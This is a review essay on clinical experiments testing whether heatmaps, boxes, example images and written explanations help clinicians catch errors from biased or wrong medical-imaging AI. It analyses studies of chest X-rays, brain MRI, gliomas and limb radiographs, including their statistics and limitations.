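The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood or enough carbon dioxide out. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, lasting damage to the airways and lungs) was a cause. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

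Two of the nine cases had no AI and set the baseline. Six had AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The ninth offered advice from a hypothetical colleague. The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heatmaps.

The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models, and each clinician saw only one of them. The first gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. The second gave a high likelihood of heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third predicted COPD whenever the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. For the other two diagnoses, clinicians saw the standard model's predictions.

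Networks pick up shortcuts like these from flawed data. Jenna Wiens, a senior author, gives an example in the University of Michigan news article about the trial, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model that learns from their records may treat being female as a sign of lower risk.

The article also shows two of the heatmaps. In a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map has a yellow cloud over the left lung. In a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's map highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, which is probably as clear a warning as a doctor could get from a heatmap. The team had trained that model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, and bones lose density with age.

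| Predictions shown | Heatmap | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who had heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (subtracting the table's rounded figures gives 2.2). The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. Even if the 2.3-point gain is real, four-fifths of the loss remained.

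However, the trial can't rule out that heatmaps halved the harm, as they seemed to in the six-reader mammogram study. Clinicians would then have recovered about 5.7 points, which is inside the interval. The trial also gives no sign that heatmaps deepened automation bias, since accuracy was slightly higher with them under both models.

The 11.3-point drop may understate the effect of the bias. MDedge, a medical news site, describes the outcome as correct diagnoses divided by total assessments. If that total includes all three diagnoses in each biased case, accuracy on the biased diagnosis alone probably fell much further, because the other two came with ordinary predictions. But a biased prediction can still be correct, since a model that predicts pneumonia in everyone over 80 is right about the patients who have it.

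The participants were also not radiologists. Their median age was 34, and hospital clinicians like them often have a radiologist's report to go on. A radiologist might have been more suspicious of a pneumonia model that focused on the collar bones.

### Why clinicians might miss the warning

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. To use the bone heatmap that way, a clinician has to notice where the colour is, realise that a pneumonia model should base its prediction on the lungs, conclude that the prediction is worthless, and then judge the case as if she had never seen it. Jabbour, as quoted by the University of Michigan, places the problem at the first of these steps, because clinicians first have to understand what the explanation means.

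In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how well they had understood them. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. If readers look no harder at a heatmap in those cases, it can't do much to warn them.

The map doesn't show why the model relied on a region, so readers may also supply their own reasons. On a frontal chest X-ray, the ribs and collar bones overlap the lungs, so a blurry patch centred on bone also covers some lung. A doctor who half suspects pneumonia can easily decide that the model detected something behind the rib. Nothing on the screen rules this out, and her interpretation makes the prediction more believable.

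Some faults aren't confined to one part of an image. A filter changes the whole X-ray, so no patch of colour on a heatmap could show that the model is responding to the filter. The heatmap would still highlight some area, and if that happened to be the lungs, it would look reasonable.

### Whether the map reflects the model

All of this assumes that the heatmap shows what the network used. The best known of several ways to check is the randomisation test, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. They made a heatmap from a trained network, then replaced its learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and made a new heatmap at each stage. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change substantially.

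Some maps barely changed when the training of the model's upper layers was erased. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to individual pixels, still drew a crisp outline of the object, much as an edge detector would. Grad-CAM's maps did change, so it passed the test.

Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. The map could still highlight the wrong place. To check, researchers need to know what the network actually used. One approach is to plant a cue, such as a small tag added to every training image with a certain diagnosis. Researchers then confirm that the network's answers follow the tag and see whether the heatmap marks it. Jabbour's biased models apply the same idea to human readers. However, a bright artificial tag is much easier to find than the faint, spread-out signs of most diseases.

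Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used about 45,000 brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large health study, without planting anything in the images. Instead, they controlled what the network had to predict. For example, they statistically adjusted measurements of the volume of the caudate, a small structure deep in the brain, so that the figures carried information about the caudate and no other region. A network that can predict the adjusted volume must be using the caudate. To confirm this, the team removed the target region from the images, and the network's predictions became almost useless.

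They then made the task harder in stages. They combined measurements from several separate regions into invented "diseases". They also trained networks to predict how much damage a person had in the brain's white matter, which let them compare the heatmap with an outline of that person's lesions. The main score was the share of the map's total colour that fell inside the correct region.

Grad-CAM's maps were diffuse, often missed the target, and failed even on simple tasks with a single region. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted large areas that had nothing to do with the answer. It divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the image. Only SmoothGrad performed well. It makes many slightly noisy copies of the scan, calculates for each copy how strongly every point affects the output, and averages the results.

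The ranking reversed on ordinary photographs. With the same implementations, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation scored well and SmoothGrad did worse. How well a method does on photographs is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on brain scans. Likewise, Grad-CAM's failure on three-dimensional brain scans doesn't mean it will fail on chest X-rays, where the classifiers in *Attention Without Grounding* passed all three checks of their heatmaps.

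Siegel and colleagues also show how easily an unfaithful heatmap could get past an expert. They took one network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan and compared its heatmaps for people with and without multiple sclerosis. Relevance propagation indicated that the network relied more on the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, in patients with the disease, while SmoothGrad indicated that it relied on them less. Both can't be true, but a neurologist could defend either, because ventricles grow with age and also in multiple sclerosis. The network might treat enlarged ventricles as a strong sign of ageing, or give them less weight because the disease enlarges them anyway.

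Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think the problem is more basic than the choice of method. They argue that an explanation that matched a network completely would be as good as an interpretable model, so anything simpler is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That seems too strong. A heatmap omits nearly everything about how a network works, but it can still correctly show that the network used the caudate, and researchers can sometimes check this. It is harder to tell whether knowing the right location helps anyone.

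### Neurosurgeons with a carefully chosen heatmap

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods on how truthfully each reflected their network's decisions. They picked the best, SmoothGrad, to give heatmaps a good chance to help. The Siegel study later reached a similar conclusion on brain MRI.

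The study recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, to read 25 brain MRIs online. Each scan showed a glioma, a tumour that grows from the brain's supporting cells, and the surgeons had to decide whether it was a glioblastoma (grade IV, the most aggressive) or a grade II or III tumour. For each scan, they first gave their own answer, which they could change after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the heatmap. Six of the 35 dropped out before finishing.

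On average, the surgeons got 82.5% of scans right alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also had the heatmap. Only the first gain was statistically significant (p = 0.002, compared with p = 0.35 for the second). With the AI's answer, each surgeon got about 1.3 more scans right out of 25. The heatmap added another 0.2, or one more for every five surgeons.

The AI alone scored 88.0%, so a surgeon who copied it every time would have done as well as the average surgeon with everything on the screen. The surgeons did roughly that, changing their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, and their decisions moved closer to its own. Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed to help because they gave no explicit reasons or clinical features that would let a doctor recognise a wrong prediction.

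The surgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement. In the four examples the paper shows, the average ratings were 7.3 and 3.1 for two scans the AI graded correctly, and 4.1 and 6.7 for two it graded incorrectly. The team picked these four to show every combination of high or low agreement and right or wrong grade, so they don't tell us how common each combination is. The team also has doubts about the reference diagnosis for the scan rated 6.7. A surgeon who trusted the AI only when the heatmap looked sensible would have been wrong on two of the four scans.

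The study provides weaker evidence about catching errors than its overall accuracy figures suggest. The AI was wrong on three of the 25 scans, so only about 100 readings involved an AI error. In each of these, the surgeon had just committed to an answer after seeing the AI's grade, and people may be reluctant to change their minds a second time within a minute. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes surgeons made after seeing the heatmap were for the worse.

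Of 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions, the same review counts 23 as positive. One of its examples is the neurosurgeons' 6-point improvement from start to finish, but 5.2 of those points came before anyone had seen a heatmap. Other studies counted as positive may have the same problem.

Other evidence on heatmaps is thin and mostly discouraging. In a crossover study with 16 participants that the review cites, orthopaedists were no more accurate when researchers added coloured saliency maps to the AI's predictions. Ten radiologists rated heatmaps of prostate MRI poorly and complained that the maps marked the wrong place, which is consistent with what Siegel and colleagues found on brain scans. The design of the map may matter, since another group of 16 readers did better with heatmaps from a network's earlier, finer-grained layers than with the usual kind.

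### Radiographers who saw the heatmap first

In all the experiments described so far, the heatmap came with or after a diagnosis, except when mammogram readers chose to open it first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) always showed the heatmap first. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to decide whether X-rays of arms, from finger to shoulder, showed anything abnormal. The participants answered unaided, then after seeing a Grad-CAM heatmap, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

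The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. The team deliberately used it to see how people respond to a poor system. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Participants | AI's diagnosis | Unaided | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3 | 40.8 | 57.3 |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0 | 53.3 | 49.4 |
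| Qualified | Right | 50.5 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.3 |

The AI's diagnosis affected participants much more than the heatmap did. From start to finish, accuracy across both groups rose 13.4 points where the AI was right and fell 4.8 points where it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Participants had more room to improve on the examinations the AI got right, because they had found those harder at first.

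With the heatmap alone, the two groups' combined accuracy stayed at 49.2% when the AI was right and fell from 62.3% to 58.8% when it was wrong. Rainey and colleagues write that the heatmap lowered accuracy on all occasions, but their table shows that qualified radiographers improved slightly when the AI was right. The only significant fall after the heatmap was on examinations that showed an abnormality, where accuracy dropped from 65.9% to 57.6%. It rose to 72.4% once participants saw the diagnosis.

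That drop makes sense if people didn't know what the colours meant. Without a diagnosis, a bright patch on a wrist could mark a suspected fracture or just the strongest signal in an image that the AI classifies as normal. A patch in the wrong place may also make a student doubt a fracture they have correctly spotted elsewhere.

Students reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps and 32.7% of diagnoses, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for qualified radiographers. The paper doesn't separate these rates by whether the AI was right. It shows the direction of the changes only through group accuracy, where switches in opposite directions cancel out.

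The study can't show which form of feedback is better, because the diagnosis always came last, after participants had seen every view of the limb, while each heatmap covered one view. Some of the gain after the diagnosis may have come from the extra looking. Participants also used their own devices, and 43% used a phone, which helps explain why their unaided accuracy was close to chance. Each person saw only three examinations, and some totals in the results table don't add up.

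Their trust in AI fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. So they had noticed that something was wrong, but on average they still followed some of the AI's wrong answers.

### Real patients in an emergency department

In 2020, a team added an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps to the ordinary workflow of an emergency department to detect signs of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. Ud Din and colleagues, who rate the study as having a low risk of bias, report that the model was accurate but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

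If so, the heatmaps neither misled these doctors nor helped them. But all the physicians saw both the prediction and the heatmap, so the study can't separate the heatmap's effect from the prediction's. The AI's output could also have had smaller effects without changing the diagnosis, such as prompting a doctor who already suspected COVID-19 to isolate a patient sooner or order another test.

The setting may explain the result better than the other information an emergency physician has, such as oxygen levels, symptoms and how ill the patient looks. Jabbour's clinicians also had symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, yet a biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. In an online survey, participants see the AI's prediction among a handful of things on the page and are asked for an answer on the next click. A doctor in a busy department may have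 formed a view before the X-ray is ready and may barely glance at the overlay.

The review calls this the only real-time deployment in its collection, though elsewhere it counts four studies with real or nearly real patient encounters. One of the other three tested an explainable AI that grades narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck from ultrasound video, and reported significantly better diagnosis at three centres. Clinicians in that study only had to grade what was on the screen, whereas in the emergency department the X-ray was one clue among several.

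## Chest X-rays: marked regions compared with example images

A marked region, such as a box, is easier to read than a heatmap. In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared boxes with another kind of explanation, a typical X-ray of the diagnosis the AI had suggested. In a press release, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), the Radiological Society of North America warned that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area. The study contains some evidence for this, but less than the warning suggests.

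### Boxes and look-alikes

The team recruited 220 US physicians, 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training, and their median age was 30. Each read eight chest X-rays online, with a short note about the patient. They had to open the X-ray before they could see the advice, which the researchers attributed to ChestAId, a fictitious AI described as performing as well as experts. Six of the eight suggestions were right and two were wrong, and the researchers varied at random which ones were wrong. The physicians could accept a suggestion, edit it or discard it.

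One group saw a box on the X-ray around the region that had supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The researchers classed the box as a local explanation and the example as a global one, although a single example shows little about how a model decides in general.

ChestAId had no model behind it. Three radiologists made all the explanations by hand, so the explanations couldn't be faithful to a model's reasoning. The experiment shows how physicians respond to boxes and examples that experts have carefully prepared. Some real networks do compare images with stored examples, or prototypes, and Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed them in *Deep Prototype Learning*. Of the 101 papers they analysed closely, 26 offered explanations based on matching parts or cases,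 and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

Each suggestion also came with a confidence figure, chosen at random between 65% and 94%. The average figure was close to the AI's actual accuracy of 75%, but individual figures didn't indicate which suggestions were wrong. To match the explanations to the figure, the radiologists drew tighter boxes and picked more classic examples when it was 80% or above, and used looser boxes and subtler examples when it was lower.

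### Better with right advice, no better with wrong

| Explanation | Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | Correct diagnoses when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 45 of 191 (23.6%) |
| Example image | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |

Boxes had a clear advantage of 7.5 points when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they were 2.5 points behind, but this gap was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a difference.

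These percentages are less precise than the published standard errors suggest. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move a figure, is given as 1.02 points for the 23.6%, but for 45 correct answers out of 191 it should be about 3.1. The published values fit a calculation that divides by all 1,735 readings in the study instead of the readings in each cell of the table. The significance tests come from a separate statistical model. If the readings are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. The study therefore can't rule out either a substantial harm or a useful benefit from boxes.

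One of the eight cases shows how a box might do harm. The X-ray was normal, but some physicians received a false AI suggestion of pneumonia in the lingula, a part of the left lung beside the heart. Eleven of 28 physicians with an example image correctly called the X-ray normal, compared with 6 of 28 with a box. Physicians with the example spent an average of 30 seconds considering the false suggestion, compared with 13 seconds when the AI correctly reported a normal X-ray. Those with boxes spent about 17 seconds whether the AI was right or wrong. Perhaps the example of real pneumonia made physicians hesitate because it looked so unlike the patient's clear lung, while the box only marked a spot where they might think they saw something abnormal.

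But this case fits the story better than most. When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians shown a box did worse than those shown an example image in four of the eight cases and better in the other four. When the AI mistook a rib fracture for a lung nodule, six of 27 physicians with a box got the diagnosis right, compared with two of 31 with an example.

Boxes shown with correct advice also helped unevenly. They raised accuracy from 46% to 64% on the rib fracture and from 80% to 97% on a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. On the other six cases, the gain was at most nine points. Fractures and hernias are easy to overlook on a chest X-ray, and a box around a real fracture lets the reader see it. When a box marks a false finding, the reader has to recognize that the finding isn't there, which an overlapping rib or vessel can make difficult.

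### Faster agreement

The argument that physicians relied too much on the AI rests mainly on a measure the researchers call simple trust. It divides the percentage agreement between a physician's final diagnosis and the AI's by the number of seconds the physician took to decide. In a simplified version, a physician who fully accepts the advice after 20 seconds scores 5, one who accepts it after 10 seconds scores 10, and one who rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10. The longer a physician takes, the closer the score is to zero, whether they accept or reject the advice.

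The term "simple trust" comes from philosophy. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) defines it as being willing to rely on someone or something without planning to gather or process more information about whether they can do the job. One of the paper's examples is a tourist who doesn't speak the local language and follows a stranger's hand gestures to the hotel.

Simple trust was higher with boxes than with examples, and separate analyses found almost the same difference for right advice (1.37 on the model's scale) and wrong advice (1.32). If boxes had helped physicians judge the advice, they should have agreed faster when it was right and either slowed down or rejected it faster when it was wrong. Because simple trust was also higher for wrong advice, the researchers describe this as reliance without verification.

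However, a box could also be quicker to verify. It directs readers to one spot, while with an example they must compare two whole X-rays of different people. Physicians spent about 19 seconds considering advice with a box and 23 seconds with an example, and not having to search could plausibly explain the difference. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, so faster readers are not necessarily being careless.

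The simple trust score can't separate these possibilities, because it counts ten seconds of careful looking the same as ten seconds of reading the AI's text and clicking "accept". The score would also rise for wrong advice if physicians accepted as much of it as before but four seconds sooner. That is close to what happened, so the result for wrong advice may be little more than the time saving counted again. The physicians also didn't record a diagnosis first, so some of those who quickly agreed with the AI may have reached the same diagnosis on their own.

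Even so, physicians didn't catch more errors with boxes, as they should have if boxes made checking easier. With either explanation, they spent less than a second longer on wrong advice than on correct advice, which suggests that most of them noticed nothing unusual. At best, boxes helped physicians check advice faster, but not find more mistakes.

On the study's website, a button next to the advice let physicians return to the full X-ray viewer. The team recorded how long each physician spent in the viewer on each case and used the total as a control in their analysis. Dividing that total into time before and after the advice would show more directly whether physicians shown boxes went back to look less often.

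### What the physicians noticed

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how confident physicians were in their diagnoses or how useful they found the advice, so they seem to have been unaware of its influence. They did rate correct advice as more useful than incorrect advice, by about 1.2 points on a nine-point scale for radiologists but only 0.4 for the other physicians.

Clinicians' preference for a display is a poor test of its safety. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians and medical students rated explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses from 1 to 5. Boxes scored 3.67 for being understandable and heatmaps 2.73, and boxes also scored much better for speed. Yet about half the participants trusted the false diagnoses across all the methods tested. Each method came with only one false diagnosis,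 so the survey can't reliably rank the methods by how many errors users miss.

Expertise also made a difference in the Prinster experiment. When the advice was right, physicians from internal and emergency medicine did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI displayed high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it displayed low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were especially swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of examples shown with low confidence.

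Another possible explanation is that the low-confidence examples were also subtler, so a radiologist may have rejected one because it didn't look much like the patient's X-ray, regardless of the percentage beside it. The experiment changed the percentage and the image together, so it can't separate their effects. The pattern also comes only from cases where the AI's advice was correct, so it doesn't show that anyone used low confidence as a reason to look for errors. That wouldn't have worked anyway, because the percentages were random.

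### Which display would a hospital choose?

A hospital choosing by accuracy would pick the boxes. At the study's 25% error rate, physicians with boxes got about 75.5% of cases right, and those with examples about 70.5%. Compared with examples, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong. Under the break-even rule from the first section, examples would therefore win only if the AI erred in more than 75% of cases, and nobody would use a system with that error rate.

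But a physician who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. The group with boxes did no better than that, and the group with examples did worse. The overall scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the physicians could act as a safeguard.

The 75% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on a loss that the study measured imprecisely. If the loss from boxes on wrong advice is actually 11 points, the worst end of the rough interval, the threshold falls to about 41%. If a mistake on wrong advice also does five times as much harm as a mistake on right advice, the threshold falls to 12%, which is within the range of systems a hospital might consider. At the other end of the interval, boxes are better in every case, so there is no threshold.

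Boxes look better in a signal detection analysis. If we treat the accuracy figures as rates of accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, *d′* is about 0.7 with boxes and 0.4 with examples. Boxes may therefore have helped physicians tell right advice from wrong, as well as making them more willing to agree, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true improvement could be close to zero. The measured improvement comes entirely from accepting more right advice. That is a good use of an explanation, but the study gives no sign that boxes helped physicians catch AI errors.

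### The missing group

Both groups had an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better or worse than none. For example, if physicians given only the AI's diagnosis would have got 40% of the cases with wrong advice right, then boxes and examples both made physicians much less accurate on those cases. Both would have helped if that figure were 10%.

Prinster's team took their cases from an earlier experiment that had the same design but no explanations. In that experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency physicians eight chest X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The wrong advice came with written findings to support it, but no marks on the image. Radiologists were about 40 points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, and the other physicians were about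 38 points less accurate.

Individuals varied greatly. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong suggestions and 28% rejected neither, so as a group they rejected about half of the wrong suggestions. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither, so that group rejected about 38%.

These rates are much higher than the 24% to 26% accuracy on wrong advice in the Prinster experiment, but the two teams scored answers differently. Gaube and colleagues counted any disagreement with wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, whatever the physician proposed instead, while Prinster's team required the right diagnosis. A physician who rejected the false nodule but missed the broken rib would therefore be marked correct under Gaube's scoring but not under Prinster's. The participants and websites also differed, and in the Prinster experiment the AI's answer was already filled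 in for anyone who chose to edit it. Given these differences, the comparison is a reason to worry that explanations made physicians more gullible, but it can't show that explanations did harm.

The 2021 experiment also suggests that some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to go along with advice. The same advice was labeled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy or that of the other physicians.

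A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), did compare advice with and without explanations, but only when the advice was right. The 223 physicians saw eight suggestions, four of them with arrows pointing to the relevant part of the X-ray. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency physicians. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant, but they were already so accurate that they had little room to improve. On the hardest case, arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably.

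Every suggestion in this study was right, so accuracy is just the rate at which physicians agreed with the advice. The arrows may have helped physicians see the evidence, or may only have made the advice more convincing. Gaube and colleagues therefore call for tests with wrong advice. Together, their two studies suggest that non-radiologists have the most to gain from explained advice when it is right and the most to lose from following it when it is wrong.

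Two other chest X-ray experiments included wrong advice and a condition without explanations. In one, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a real AI's score alone or the score with a heatmap. Those with heatmaps performed 4.7 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). This is stronger evidence that explanations can help than anything in the Prinster experiment. But the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, with two missed lesions and three false alarms. An overall gain of that size could come from radiologists accepting more correct scores, overruling more wrong ones, or both.

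*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) scored the errors separately. It analysed five radiologists' decisions on whether patients in 90 X-rays needed a follow-up CT scan. A fake AI called four cancers normal and raised eight false alarms. The radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time when reading alone and 33.0% of the time when they saw the AI's verdict. They missed them 20.7% of the time when the AI also drew boxes on the images it called abnormal.

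The improvement with boxes was statistically significant, but it amounts to two or three readings out of 20. It appeared on images that had no box because the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. On the false alarms, which did have boxes, the radiologists wrongly asked for a scan in 80.5% of readings. The rate was 86.0% without the box, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 51.4% when they read alone.

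## Chest X-rays and radiology cases: written explanations

A written explanation can name what is in an image and connect it to a diagnosis, while a box or heatmap can only point to part of the image. The written explanation therefore gives readers more to check, but it may also be more persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations of chest X-ray findings with heatmaps and with no explanation, a condition the Prinster experiment lacked. They also had radiologists rate every explanation separately from the diagnosis, so they could see what happens when a wrong diagnosis comes with a good explanation.

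### One model presented as four

The 85 participants ranged from medical students to radiology trainees, mostly in the United Kingdom and Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. The researchers screened them with three test images. Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with text, or with both. Each suggestion was a single finding, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

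The AI was right in 70% of cases, so each participant saw about six wrong suggestions per condition. Across all participants, that is roughly 510 readings with wrong advice per condition, more than twice as many as for either display in the Prinster experiment.

Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but all four were the same network. The researchers hoped this story would keep people's opinion of one display from affecting how they used the next. They also randomised the order of the conditions.

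The network first predicts a finding and then writes text about it, so when it wrongly predicts pneumonia, the text is also about pneumonia. The team trained it on passages from radiology reports that link a finding to evidence on the X-ray, with details such as location, size and certainty. As a result, its text reads like part of a radiologist's report. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells.

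Because the AI always named a finding, all its errors were false alarms. The experiment can't show how explanations affect readers when an AI misses something, which is when the Nottingham mammogram readers did badly.

### Rating the explanation separately from the diagnosis

Three experienced radiologists reviewed 160 examples of the network's output. They first judged whether each suggested finding was present, and their majority view determined whether the advice counted as correct. They then rated the correctness of the heatmap, the text, and the two together on a 1-to-7 scale.

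Radiologists who agreed with the AI's diagnosis rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding in that image. Those who disagreed rated how correctly it highlighted features that would be relevant to the finding. So if the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia but describes a hazy patch in the right lower lung, its explanation can still score well, provided the patch is there and could suggest pneumonia.

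The team averaged the three ratings and picked 80 examples for the experiment, with correctness scores spread as evenly as possible. They left out any image that one radiologist had marked "not present" and another "definitely present". Splitting the explanations at the median score gives four combinations, and the paper illustrates each with a case.

| | Explanation in the lower half for correctness | Explanation in the upper half for correctness |
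|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | **Revealing.** The AI wrongly suggests atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung). The poor explanations help participants spot the error. | **Misleading.** The AI wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs). The good explanations lead participants to agree. |
| AI right | **Confusing.** The AI correctly identifies aspiration (food or fluid breathed into the lungs). The poor explanations lower accuracy. | **Convincing.** The AI correctly identifies pneumonia. Accuracy is high, especially with text. |

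An explanation that scored in the upper half was better than most but could still contain mistakes. The "misleading" results also rest on few images, since only 24 of the 80 suggestions were wrong and explanations of wrong suggestions tended to score lower. It is also debatable whether some of those 24 were wrong. The radiologists' agreement on whether a finding was present had a kappa between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

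### Text made wrong advice harder to reject

Accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI's advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. Participants who saw only text also agreed with the AI more often overall, in 67.3% of cases compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays.

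These results compare one explanation with another. The clearest sign that a text explanation can be worse than none comes from the "misleading" cases, in which the advice was wrong but the text scored in the upper half for correctness. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice in these cases than when they had no explanation. The images could have caused this, because wrong advice is probably tempting even without an explanation if the image contains plausible evidence for it. To allow for that, Kayser and colleagues compared these cases with unexplained advice on images whose explanations had also scored well on average. The two sets of images were similar, though not necessarily identical.

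The AI erred on 30% of the cases, so a 7.3-point loss on those cases lowers overall accuracy by only 2.2 points, and a 3.1-point gain on the other 70% would offset it. Roughly the same pattern would appear if text only made participants more likely to agree with the AI, as in the middle row of the hypothetical table in the first section. If the AI had erred on only 10% of cases, the same gain and loss would have put text alone about 2 points ahead of text with a heatmap.

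The evidence against text is not especially strong. The team ran many comparisons, and some effects lost significance after a correction for this. When the advice was wrong, the differences between text and the other displays had p-values not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. They deserve more caution than the benefit of combining text with a heatmap, which remained significant after the correction.

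### A true description of a false diagnosis

A factually correct explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive, even to a careful reader who checks the facts. On a chest X-ray, blood, pus and watery fluid in the air sacs can all look like white patches. An explanation supporting a diagnosis of alveolar haemorrhage might correctly describe patches in both lungs. The reader finds the patches as described and feels reassured. But the mistake is in inferring bleeding from the patches, and confirming that they are there doesn't test that inference. To catch the error, the reader has to think of what else could cause the same appearance, and an explanation written to support one diagnosis doesn't help with that.

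This also complicates efforts to improve explanations. If a developer makes the text more accurate without changing the diagnoses, both right and wrong diagnoses will more often come with good support. In the experiment, better explanations raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, although both effects were weaker for text than for the displays with heatmaps.

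AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers assessed 100 cases with suggestions and rationales from language models. Higher-quality rationales made readers' odds of rejecting a correct suggestion 21% lower and their odds of accepting a wrong one 71% higher.

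In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump in the chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, when she had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality and described a well-defined nodule that took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion.

Song's team did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the wrong suggestions with the best rationales may simply have been the most plausible ones. This objection is weaker for Kayser's experiment because it included a condition without explanations. In Song's study, readers with more expertise had 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

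### What the heatmap added

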